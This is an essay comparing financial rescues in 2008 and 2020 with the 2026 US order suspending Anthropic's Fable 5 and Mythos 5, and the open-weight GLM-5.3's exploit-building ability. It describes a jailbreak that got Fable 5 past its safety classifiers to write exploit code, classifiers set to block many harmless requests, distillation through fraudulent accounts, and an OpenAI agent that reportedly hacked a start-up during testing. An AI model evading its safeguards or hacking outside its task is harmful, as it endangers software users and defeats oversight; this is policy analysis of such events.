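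The projects are equally good in both cases, and only the depositors' expectations differ. Diamond and Dybvig point out that almost anything could change those expectations, including a poor earnings report or a run on another bank.

They consider two main remedies. The first is for the bank to announce that it will stop paying after a set number of withdrawals. If it stops after 25 in the example, the patient depositors know that enough will be left for them and have no reason to run. This works perfectly only when the bank knows how many people will need cash. Otherwise, some of those people may be unable to withdraw.

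A government guarantee avoids that problem. If depositors believe the promise, the patient ones leave their money in the bank, and the government may never have to pay. The government's power to tax makes the promise believable without the large reserves a private insurer would need. The guarantee costs this little only because the model's investments are safe. When bankers can choose riskier ones, Diamond and Dybvig expect that insurance would need to be paired with regulation.

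### September 2008

Lehman Brothers, a large investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The Reserve Primary Fund, which had about $62 billion of assets, held $785 million of Lehman's debt. When other funds had suffered losses in the past, their parent companies had put in money to restore the $1 share price in all but one case. Reserve's managers could not do this, and on 16 September they cut the fund's share price to 97 cents.

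Crane Data, a trade publication, reported that the fund's assets fell by $27.3 billion in two days, to $35.3 billion. Even if the Lehman debt had been worthless, the loss spread across all the investors would have been only about 1.3 cents a share. If everyone who asked to leave in those two days had received $1 a share, the remaining investors would have lost about 2.2 cents a share.

Reserve later sold the debt for 22 cents on the dollar, and by January 2010 investors had recovered more than 98 cents of every dollar they held in the fund, according to the SEC's *Reserve Primary Fund Distributes Assets to Investors* (2010). But they had waited more than a year for some of that money, and in September 2008 nobody knew how large the loss would be or which fund might be next.

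Investors withdrew $439 billion from money market funds between 10 September and 1 October, according to *United States*, a Yale New Bagehot Project case study of the Treasury's response. They also left funds that were safer than Reserve. Much of the money went into funds that bought only government debt. The funds losing investors stopped buying or renewing commercial paper, the short-term debt that many companies rely on for cash. Within a month of Lehman's failure, the amount of commercial paper outstanding had fallen by $300 billion.

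The government announced two rescue programmes on 19 September. In the first, the US Treasury guaranteed the balances investors held that day in any eligible fund that paid a fee. It excluded money added later because officials feared that an open offer would pull deposits out of banks. Reserve had already broken the buck and did not qualify. The Treasury backed the guarantee with a $50 billion fund that it normally used to stabilise exchange rates, although the guarantee came to cover more than $3.2 trillion, or 93% of the industry's assets.

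In the second programme, the Federal Reserve acted as lender of last resort, through banks. It was not allowed to buy the funds' commercial paper outright. Some funds had no authority to borrow, and others feared that investors would flee if they learned of a loan. So the Federal Reserve lent to banks, which used the money to buy asset-backed commercial paper, the kind that conduits issued, from the funds:

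1. A fund that needs cash sells paper to a bank for $1,000, the value in the fund's own accounts, even if the market would pay less.
2. The bank borrows the $1,000 from the Federal Reserve and hands over the paper as security.
3. When the paper falls due, the bank collects the money and repays the loan. If the issuer defaults, the bank can simply give up the paper, and the Federal Reserve takes the loss.

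The fund gets its cash without a forced sale, and the investors who stay are no worse off. The Yale New Bagehot Project's *The Asset-Backed Commercial Paper Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility (US)* explains that officials could set up the facility over a weekend because the banks already had borrowing agreements with the central bank. Lending began on 22 September and peaked at $152.1 billion on 1 October.

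Neither programme cost the public anything. The Treasury's guarantee expired on 18 September 2009 with no losses and about $1.2 billion in fees (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Treasury Announces Expiration of Guarantee Program for Money Market Funds*, 2009). The banks repaid the Federal Reserve in full, with $543 million in interest. But the public had carried a large risk for a small fee. Funds paid the Treasury only 4 to 6 cents a year for every $100 it covered, and Congress's oversight panel for the rescues thought a private insurer would have charged more.

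It is hard to say how much each programme did to stop the run. The oversight panel gave the guarantee part of the credit, and in Diamond and Dybvig's model such a promise can calm investors without any payment. But many parent companies were also supporting their funds, and the Federal Reserve's loans began within days. Federal Reserve economists found that withdrawals slowed more at funds holding more of the paper that banks could buy with those loans, which suggests the lending had its own effect.

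### March 2020

The second run began with the COVID-19 pandemic, and no fund had suffered a loss like Reserve's. *The Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility* (Anadu, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) reports that the assets of US prime funds, which can lend to banks and companies as well as to governments, fell by $143 billion between 6 and 26 March 2020, or 19% of their total at the end of 2019. In September 2008, they had fallen by 18% in a month. In the 2020 run, assets fell by 33% at prime funds open to institutions such as businesses and by 10% at those reserved for individuals.

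Part of the trouble came from a reform that the SEC had adopted in 2014 to prevent runs. If a prime fund's weekly liquid assets, roughly what it could turn into cash within a week, fell below 30% of its total assets, it could charge departing investors up to 2% or suspend withdrawals for up to ten business days. Suspension is Diamond and Dybvig's first remedy, and in their model it works because patient depositors lose nothing by waiting. But a company that may need its cash next week can't safely wait, so when it saw a fund's liquidity falling towards 30%, it was sensible to withdraw before the fund reached that threshold.

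The data fit this explanation. Among US institutional funds, those that started with weekly liquid assets 10 percentage points lower lost an extra 1.1% of their assets per day. The reform was not the only cause, since individuals' withdrawals did not vary with liquidity in this way, and some bond funds that were never subject to these rules also lost a lot of money.

On 18 March 2020 the Federal Reserve announced a new version of its 2008 lending programme, which accepted many more kinds of security. The Treasury put up $10 billion to absorb any losses. Lending began on 23 March and came to about $58 billion, and the programme closed a year later without a loss. Withdrawals slowed more at US funds than at offshore dollar funds, which held similar assets but could not use the programme. The lending therefore probably helped, beyond any general recovery in confidence.

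### Whether rescues encourage more risk

Moral hazard occurs when people take more risk because they expect someone else to cover the losses. Money market funds had moved into riskier assets before 2008 to offer higher returns, and the oversight panel feared that the guarantee would lead the industry to expect help in the next crisis. In October 2008, Congress barred the Treasury from using its exchange-rate fund for another such guarantee without approval, but it temporarily lifted the ban in 2020. The Treasury offered no new guarantee, but the industry got help a second time through Federal Reserve lending.

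The terms of the 2008 loans were also open to criticism. The banks took almost no risk, yet State Street reported earning $75.6 million from the programme, and JPMorgan earned an estimated $93 million. Because the Federal Reserve lent the full value of qualifying paper, funds had a reason to sell their riskiest qualifying paper. For the first nine months, funds did not have to show that investors were leaving. After the Federal Reserve began requiring this in June 2009, nobody used the programme again.

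William Nelson, a Federal Reserve official, replied in 2011 that less attractive terms might have failed to stop the run and led to a far worse crisis. A rescue can also be unpleasant to use, as with the Treasury's guarantee, which required any fund that claimed on it to close and sell everything it held. Parent companies apparently preferred to cover losses themselves, and the government paid nothing, though it had expected to lose $2.5 billion.

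Diamond and Dybvig similarly argue that deposit insurance can protect depositors while a failed bank's owners and managers still suffer. A central bank that always rescues banks in trouble gives them a reason to take the same risks, because it will then have to rescue them all. But if it keeps the right to refuse, doubts about whether it will help can start a run.

The 2020 run is weaker evidence of moral hazard than it may seem, because investors who were sure of a rescue would have had no reason to leave. But fund managers could have counted on help when they chose investments in calmer years, and a well-designed rescue does little to prevent that. The strong case for rescuing the funds in 2008 was also a case for stricter rules soon afterwards, which were slow to come.

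### How the business came back under the rules

Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley came under bank regulation within a week of Lehman's failure. Both investment banks relied heavily on short-term loans secured on their securities. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article on the regulatory perimeter explains that in a run on such a firm, lenders refuse to renew their loans or demand more collateral, and the firm has to sell assets into a falling market.

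On 21 September 2008 the Federal Reserve approved applications by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to become bank holding companies, which own a bank and come under Federal Reserve supervision as a group. Both firms could already borrow from an emergency programme for securities dealers, but that was temporary. Their new status gave them a more lasting link to the central bank, which reassured their lenders. In return they accepted the capital rules for banking groups and closer supervision than they had received as groups under the SEC's voluntary scheme. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it hard for them to go back, because a large banking group that had taken government capital in the crisis would normally stay under Federal Reserve supervision even if it gave up its bank.

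Money market funds already had a regulator, so bringing them back under the rules meant tightening the ones they had. The SEC has had to correct its own work. Its current rules, set out in the SEC's *Money Market Fund Reforms* (2023) and the SEC's *Statement on the Adoption of Money Market Fund Reforms*, undo part of the 2014 reform:

| | After the 2014 reform | After the 2023 reform |
|---|---|---|
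| Suspending withdrawals when liquidity is low | Prime funds could, for up to ten business days | No longer allowed |
| Fees on departing investors | Depended on the fund's weekly liquid assets | Required at institutional prime and tax-exempt funds when net withdrawals pass 5% in a day, unless the cost to the fund is tiny |
| Minimum share of assets that a fund can turn into cash within a day | 10% | 25% |
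| Minimum share that it can turn into cash within a week | 30% | 50% |

The 2014 reform also ended the fixed $1 price for institutional prime funds, whose shares now rise and fall with the market value of their assets. This weakens the incentive to leave first in the worked example, because investors who leave after a loss bear their share of it. Some incentive remains because the first to leave can still collect cash before the fund has to sell its less liquid assets at low prices. The new fee is meant to charge them for this advantage.

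The fund industry thinks the fee has done damage. Weinberg and Naylor (2025), writing for the industry's trade association, the Investment Company Institute, report in *Sold Under False Pretenses* that the number of institutional prime funds fell from 35 to 14 between June 2023 and October 2024, and their assets from $631 billion to $322 billion. They argue that the fee is hard to calculate, that the SEC never gave the public a proper chance to comment on it, and that only the largest firms could afford to comply.

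Their own figures also support a more favourable view. About $280 billion of the money that left went to other money market funds, including at least $236 billion to government funds, which investors had fled to in both crises. This is close to the opposite of leakage, because a tighter rule moved money to a safer place inside the regulatory perimeter. The shift also left less of the funds' money to lend to banks and companies, which may be a real drawback.

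At the end of 2019, government funds held 69% of the money in US money market funds. By 2 December 2026 they held 83%, or $6.69 trillion of $8.08 trillion, according to figures in EconoTimes' *Money Market Fund Assets Rise $96.74 Billion to $8.08 Trillion* (2026). The remaining prime funds can still suffer runs, and the new fee might make one worse. The SEC accepted that the possibility of fees seems to have encouraged withdrawals in 2020.

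Britain is still rewriting its rules. In 2023, its financial regulator proposed that all money market funds hold 50% of their holdings in assets they can turn into cash within a week. After the industry objected, the regulator now plans to expect 40% from funds with a stable price and 20% from the others, International Adviser's *FCA proposes new rules for money market funds* reports. The government said it would introduce legislation to repeal the old rules by the end of 2026.

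### Why governments could do this

The firms' debts fell due within days or weeks, so they could not wait for the trouble to pass. Goldman Sachs needed its lenders to keep renewing their loans and went to the Federal Reserve itself, so the Federal Reserve did not have to find the firm or prove that it was doing a bank's work.

Shadow banking also needed cash that only the state could supply in a panic, when private lenders try to keep their own. A central bank can create as much as it chooses to lend, which gives the authorities great bargaining power for a short time. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley accepted permanent supervision as part of their arrangement with the authorities. Money market funds received a guarantee and emergency loans for little more than a fee. By the time the SEC adopted its 2014 reform, the funds no longer needed help, which may be one reason the reform was too weak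 to prevent a second rescue in 2020.

The third reason is legal. Katharina Pistor, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *A Legal Theory of Finance* (2013) that financial assets consist of legal claims, which are worth little if no court will enforce them. But strictly enforcing every claim in a crisis could bring down the whole system. Pistor therefore expects governments to bend the rules when the system's survival is at stake, especially for the institutions at its centre.

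The events of 2008 fit her account well. The Treasury used a fund meant for exchange rates to guarantee American investments, and the oversight panel doubted that this was legal. Bank regulators waived capital requirements for the paper that banks bought with Federal Reserve loans. Reserve's investors, who had no guarantee, had to rely on the courts. They filed about 30 lawsuits, and the fund held back $3.5 billion while these were pending. The SEC warned that investors would race one another to win judgments against a limited pool of money, which would have been much like a second run. In November 2009 a federal judge removed the reason to race by ordering the fund to pay everyone the same proportion of what they were owed.

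These conditions are largely missing once someone has downloaded an AI model's weights. The user has no lenders who might refuse to renew a loan next week, and needs computing power rather than central bank money. A court can punish someone for keeping or misusing the weights, but every copy of the file will work just as well after the judgment. The Treasury's guarantee worked because it removed the fear that was driving investors out, but a promise of money cannot prevent misuse of a model in the same way. The public insurance that some people have proposed for AI disasters could compensate victims, but it would not reduce the damage an attacker with a capable model could do.

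## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026: a hosted model switched off

A government has much more power over an AI model that nobody has downloaded. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By about 10 that night customers everywhere had lost access, and both models were back less than three weeks later. This is the AI case closest to finance, because the authorities could act through one firm that its customers depended on daily.

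### Release and shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for defenders. Fable 5 was available to everyone, but smaller AI systems called classifiers checked users' requests and blocked any that looked like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set these classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would probably still not reach anything dangerous.

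Getting past such safeguards is called jailbreaking. Within days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to do it. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

On the morning of 12 June, officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m.

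News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff, unless they were permanent residents. Americans could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both for every customer. Its older models stayed available.

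### The case for the order and against it

Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave one publicly. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account: the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and they reluctantly imposed the control after the company refused. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of Commerce's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision and said that no such review was necessary.

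Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. As the company understood it, the jailbreak essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws Anthropic had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model, since nobody yet knows how to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set out a fair process based on technical facts.

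Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and all of them could produce the same exploit code. This is good evidence that the code Amazon obtained was not unusual, but it shows less about what a better jailbreak might have extracted from the underlying model, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to offer without strong safeguards. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought the company had invited the order by describing its product as a munition in its publicity.

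Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome. But the government published no evidence that anyone had reached the more dangerous abilities. Anthropic also reports that Commerce's AI testers examined the safeguards in place before and after the incident and found both sets extremely strong. On that evidence, a worldwide shutdown looks out of proportion to the flaw. A pause of a few days while experts checked the flaw would have been easier to defend.

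Some observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar hacking capabilities. Sacks denied any connection to the Pentagon dispute, according to Fortune (2026).

### How the models came back

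Mythos 5 returned first, while Fable 5 stayed off. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, which made practical sense given Rozenshtein's warning that the government might be shutting out some of the researchers it needed to fix the problem.

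On 30 June Lutnick removed the requirement for both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had promised in return to look for security risks and report them, disclose any malicious activity involving either model, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Anthropic separately offered officials earlier access to test its most capable models and their safeguards before release, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

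The company also trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Fable 5 came back on 1 July and was available again through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services soon afterwards.

Unlike the authorities after the 2008 rescue of money market funds, the government kept its bargaining power, because Commerce can reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its promises or circumstances change. A June executive order set out a voluntary scheme in which developers show new models to the government before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau can limit a model's spread if they ignore the scheme. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released its next models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request.

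### Why the recall worked

Three conditions made it possible to end all use of the models in one evening:

1. The weights stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled or contracted for, so a user needed those servers again for every new question.
2. One firm could cut off everyone. Many businesses had built Fable 5 into their own products, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to check for software that might be sending it requests without their knowledge. None of that software could run the model without Anthropic's consent.
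3. The firm was within reach of US law. Anthropic has its headquarters and much of its business in the United States, and it had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. It thought the order was wrong and obeyed it within hours.

A Fable 5 user needed Anthropic to keep answering, much as Goldman Sachs in 2008 needed its lenders to keep renewing their loans. But the Federal Reserve had something Goldman wanted, while the Commerce Department relied on the threat of penalties. A lender that declines to renew a loan also gets its money back, whereas Anthropic could not take back the answers it had already given.

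Theft of the weights before 12 June would have defeated the recall, because the thief's copy would have gone on working.

### What the recall could not undo

Fable 5 had been on general release for three days when it was switched off. Anyone who had obtained working attack code on 10 June still had it on 13 June, and anyone who had found a vulnerability could still use it until the software's maintainers fixed it and users installed the fix. A rival could also have saved the model's answers and distilled them into a second model, and switching Fable 5 off would not have removed anything the second model had learned. The short release limited how much anyone could collect, which is a reason for a government to act early if it acts at all.

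Anthropic could at least review past use, because it had required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks and misuse. Those records might show who had asked for what, and whom to warn.

### The cost to legitimate users

The order also took the models away from people trying to make software safer. In *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, a group of security experts led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, asked the government to reverse the order. More than 100 people eventually signed. The group argued that the shutdown hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and that other leading models had the same weakness Amazon had found. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* adds that many of the developers who keep software safe are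 not US citizens. Allied governments also lost access, and the limited return on 26 June covered only American organisations.

SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* also reports an objection from Zack Korman, co-founder of a security start-up, that most defenders had never had access to Mythos 5's hacking abilities. This is a fair point, and Fable 5 blocked much security work by design. The clearest loss to defence was therefore probably among the Glasswing partners, who went without Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. Most defenders lost a very good general programming model, but weaker ones were still available.

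TechSpot reports that Legion LegalTech, a small company in San Jose that builds AI tools for lawyers, claimed each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive. Some problems continued after the order ended. The new classifier stops more harmless coding requests than the old one did, and users complained about this within days of the model's return.

A recall can also cause leakage. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that countries that see Washington cut off leading models have a strong incentive to build their own or buy from less restrictive suppliers. A foreign business worried about losing access overnight might choose a somewhat weaker open-weight model because nobody can switch it off. Commerce would then have less control over the next dangerous capability than it had over this one.

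### Whether access is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell a single company that it needs a licence, with immediate effect. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a rule about items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither is an obvious basis for an order that also covered civilians in countries such as Canada.

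Under US rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Handing over a model's weights would probably qualify. It is harder to say whether Fable 5's users received an export, because they got answers to their prompts but never saw the model's weights or code.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds most of the precedents unfavourable to the government. In 2016 BIS said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Three BIS opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, which the industry reads as exempting remote use of cloud software, were still on its website in June. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

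Distillation gives the government a better argument. If a rival can rebuild much of a model's ability from its answers, then access may amount to a slow transfer of the technology. The Harvard essay counters that export rules do not treat sharing a program's object code, the form that a computer runs, as a release to a foreign national, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, a chat with a model should not count as an export just because distillation is possible. This is persuasive as a reading of the rules but less satisfying as policy, because distillation is one of the main ways AI capabilities leak.

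Rozenshtein also raises the theory that some answers could themselves be controlled technology, such as information needed to build cyberattack tools. That theory would support banning those answers better than banning the whole model. He thinks export law fits the weights best. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them alone would have affected the company's foreign employees, not ordinary users, and would not have led to a recall.

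Legion sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which restored Legion's access, so the case was no longer urgent.

### The European power to recall a model

The European Union has a formal procedure for what Commerce improvised. Article 93 of its AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce this from 2 August 2026, seven weeks after Lutnick's letter.

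| | US order of June 2026 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Test for acting | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence, and national security | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
| Reasons | None in the letter beyond the legal provisions | The Commission must state its exact grounds |
| Time to respond | 90 minutes by telephone, by the company's account | Normally at least ten working days, less in an emergency |
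| Penalty for refusing | Civil and criminal penalties | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can evaluate the model itself before acting. It can also open a structured dialogue with the provider and make any resulting promises legally binding, which would have suited the June settlement well. An EU recall would be easier to confine to its target, since a provider can estimate where a request comes from much more easily than it can establish a user's nationality. The drawback is that the process is slow. Ten working days would be a long time if a model were giving attackers a new weapon, and the Commission would have to rely on the exception for emergencies.

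Some members of Congress want the US government to have a clearer power to shut down AI models. In July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI agent hacked a start-up during testing, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

### The same order against public weights

On 18 June, Lieu also wrote to Lutnick with three other House members, asking whether open-weight models still in public use had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Anthropic's tests suggest that they did for the exploit code in Amazon's report, since Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models. An American export order would not bind Moonshot in China, and Moonshot could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

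Suppose instead that Commerce sent the letter to an American developer that had published its model's weights a month earlier. The developer could close its own service, take down the download page and stop releasing improvements. Commerce could send similar letters to American cloud companies that host the model. If 1,000 organisations were using it, 600 through those services and 400 on their own machines, the orders could cut off the 600 overnight. The other 400 would be unaffected, and any of the 600 could resume using the model by finding a copy elsewhere and renting computers to run it.

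US export law might not reach even that far, because it exempts software that is already widely available. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, but the developer is no longer one of them. The EU's recall power has the same limit. The AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as a measure that aims to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. The developer of an open-weight model could attempt a recall by asking everyone to delete their copies. Companies with legal departments, including some that were using the model for defence, might well comply, but attackers would have no reason to.

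## GLM-5.3 in 2026: a restricted capability becomes a public download

Two months after the order against Fable 5, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model whose weights it intended to publish. By early September 2026, anyone could download it. GLM-5.3 was about as good at building exploits as a model Anthropic had kept from the public in April. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make the program do something its owner would not allow.

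### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, on 7 April 2026. It was a general-purpose model, but Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that it stood out for its skill in computer security. Earlier models could find flaws, but a flaw does little harm until someone works out how to exploit it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, explained that Mythos Preview worried them most because it could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those into a complete one. This was a main reason Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing.

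Anthropic expected other developers to catch up. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Z.ai considered the model's hacking ability serious enough to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners controlled access. Z.ai conceded that it could not control how people used the model once the weights were public.

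*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights. The delay was sensible but could not achieve much. It gave partners two weeks to look for flaws in their own software, but anyone who downloaded the weights could later remove the safeguards that Z.ai had improved during that time.

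Z.ai seems to have kept roughly to its timetable. In early October, Blanco (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3* that the weights had been public for more than a month, which fits a release around the end of August.

Z.ai's page *GLM-5.3* on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, lists 753 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the model's weights. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model uses 40 billion of them to process each token, or fragment of text. Z.ai had not announced a licence for the full model at launch. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, carry the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the work for almost any purpose.

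No American rule prevented the release. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing new models covers certain closed models but reportedly not open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Even if the framework had covered open models, GLM-5.3's Chinese developer could have chosen not to take part.

### How close the two models are

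In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models at finding flaws but was well behind them at exploiting flaws. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, write that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws and confirming that they are real, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests exploit building, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. In each task, a model gets a version of V8 with a known flaw and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, explains that the score is the share of 16 milestones the model reaches, averaged over the tasks. The milestones range from crashing the program to making it run any code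 the attacker chooses.

| Model | Announced in 2026 | Public weights | ExploitBench score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | No | 57.2% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June | Yes | 21.4% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June | Yes | 24.4% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | No | 78.0% | Z.ai |
| Kimi K3 | July | Yes | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August | Yes | 54.4% | Z.ai |

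GLM-5.3 scores far below Mythos 5 but only about three points below Mythos Preview. The two testers' results for GLM-5.2 also differ by three points, so a gap of that size means little.

Anthropic's post of 29 September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), made a more direct comparison and concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits without human help. According to Blanco, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference that could well be chance.

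The absolute rates depend heavily on how the test is run, as an earlier government evaluation shows. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026. It reports that the most capable closed models reached the top milestone, running any code they chose, on about 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 in the same tests, never reached it. Little more than a month after publication, an open-weight model had roughly matched Mythos Preview.

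Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it had some interest in the result, but other testers' findings broadly agree. CAISI's assessment of 17 September, which Fasano and colleagues quote, found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. Japan's AI Safety Institute found on 30 October that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

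In a test by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Carrying out a whole attack is harder than exploiting one known flaw. The result was the best Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though still behind the leading closed models.

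Another test was closer to everyday conditions. Fixes for flaws in the Firefox browser appear in its public code before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. GLM-5.3's safeguards against misuse were also weak in Anthropic's tests.

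The evidence therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that the public could download roughly the exploit-building capability Anthropic had restricted in April, but not what it was restricting by August.

### Reproducing the ability

Z.ai produced a model with an ability similar to Mythos Preview's, which took a skilled company and a lot of computing. Other people then duplicated Z.ai's finished weights, which takes almost no skill or computing. Neither step required Anthropic's weights. People often say that Z.ai "copied" Mythos Preview, but this confuses the two steps.

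GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all of the improvement to post-training, the training a model receives after its long initial run. Z.ai had the model attempt tasks in simulated workspaces and rewarded success. According to DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws but did not set out to double its score for exploiting them. On ExploitGym, another test of exploit building, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks within six hours, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2. The best closed model in Z.ai's comparison solved 293.

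Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 just 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2. A regulator who approved the base model in June would have had no reason to examine the same base model again in August, unless the rules also covered later training. GLM-5.2's weights were also public, so other developers could have built on the same model. An open-weight model gives outsiders its current abilities and a starting point for developing new ones, and they would keep that starting point even if the improved version were withdrawn.

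Distillation might also have helped. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three other Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Anthropic did not name Z.ai. In April, a White House memo accused Chinese organisations of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and China's foreign ministry called the charge groundless.

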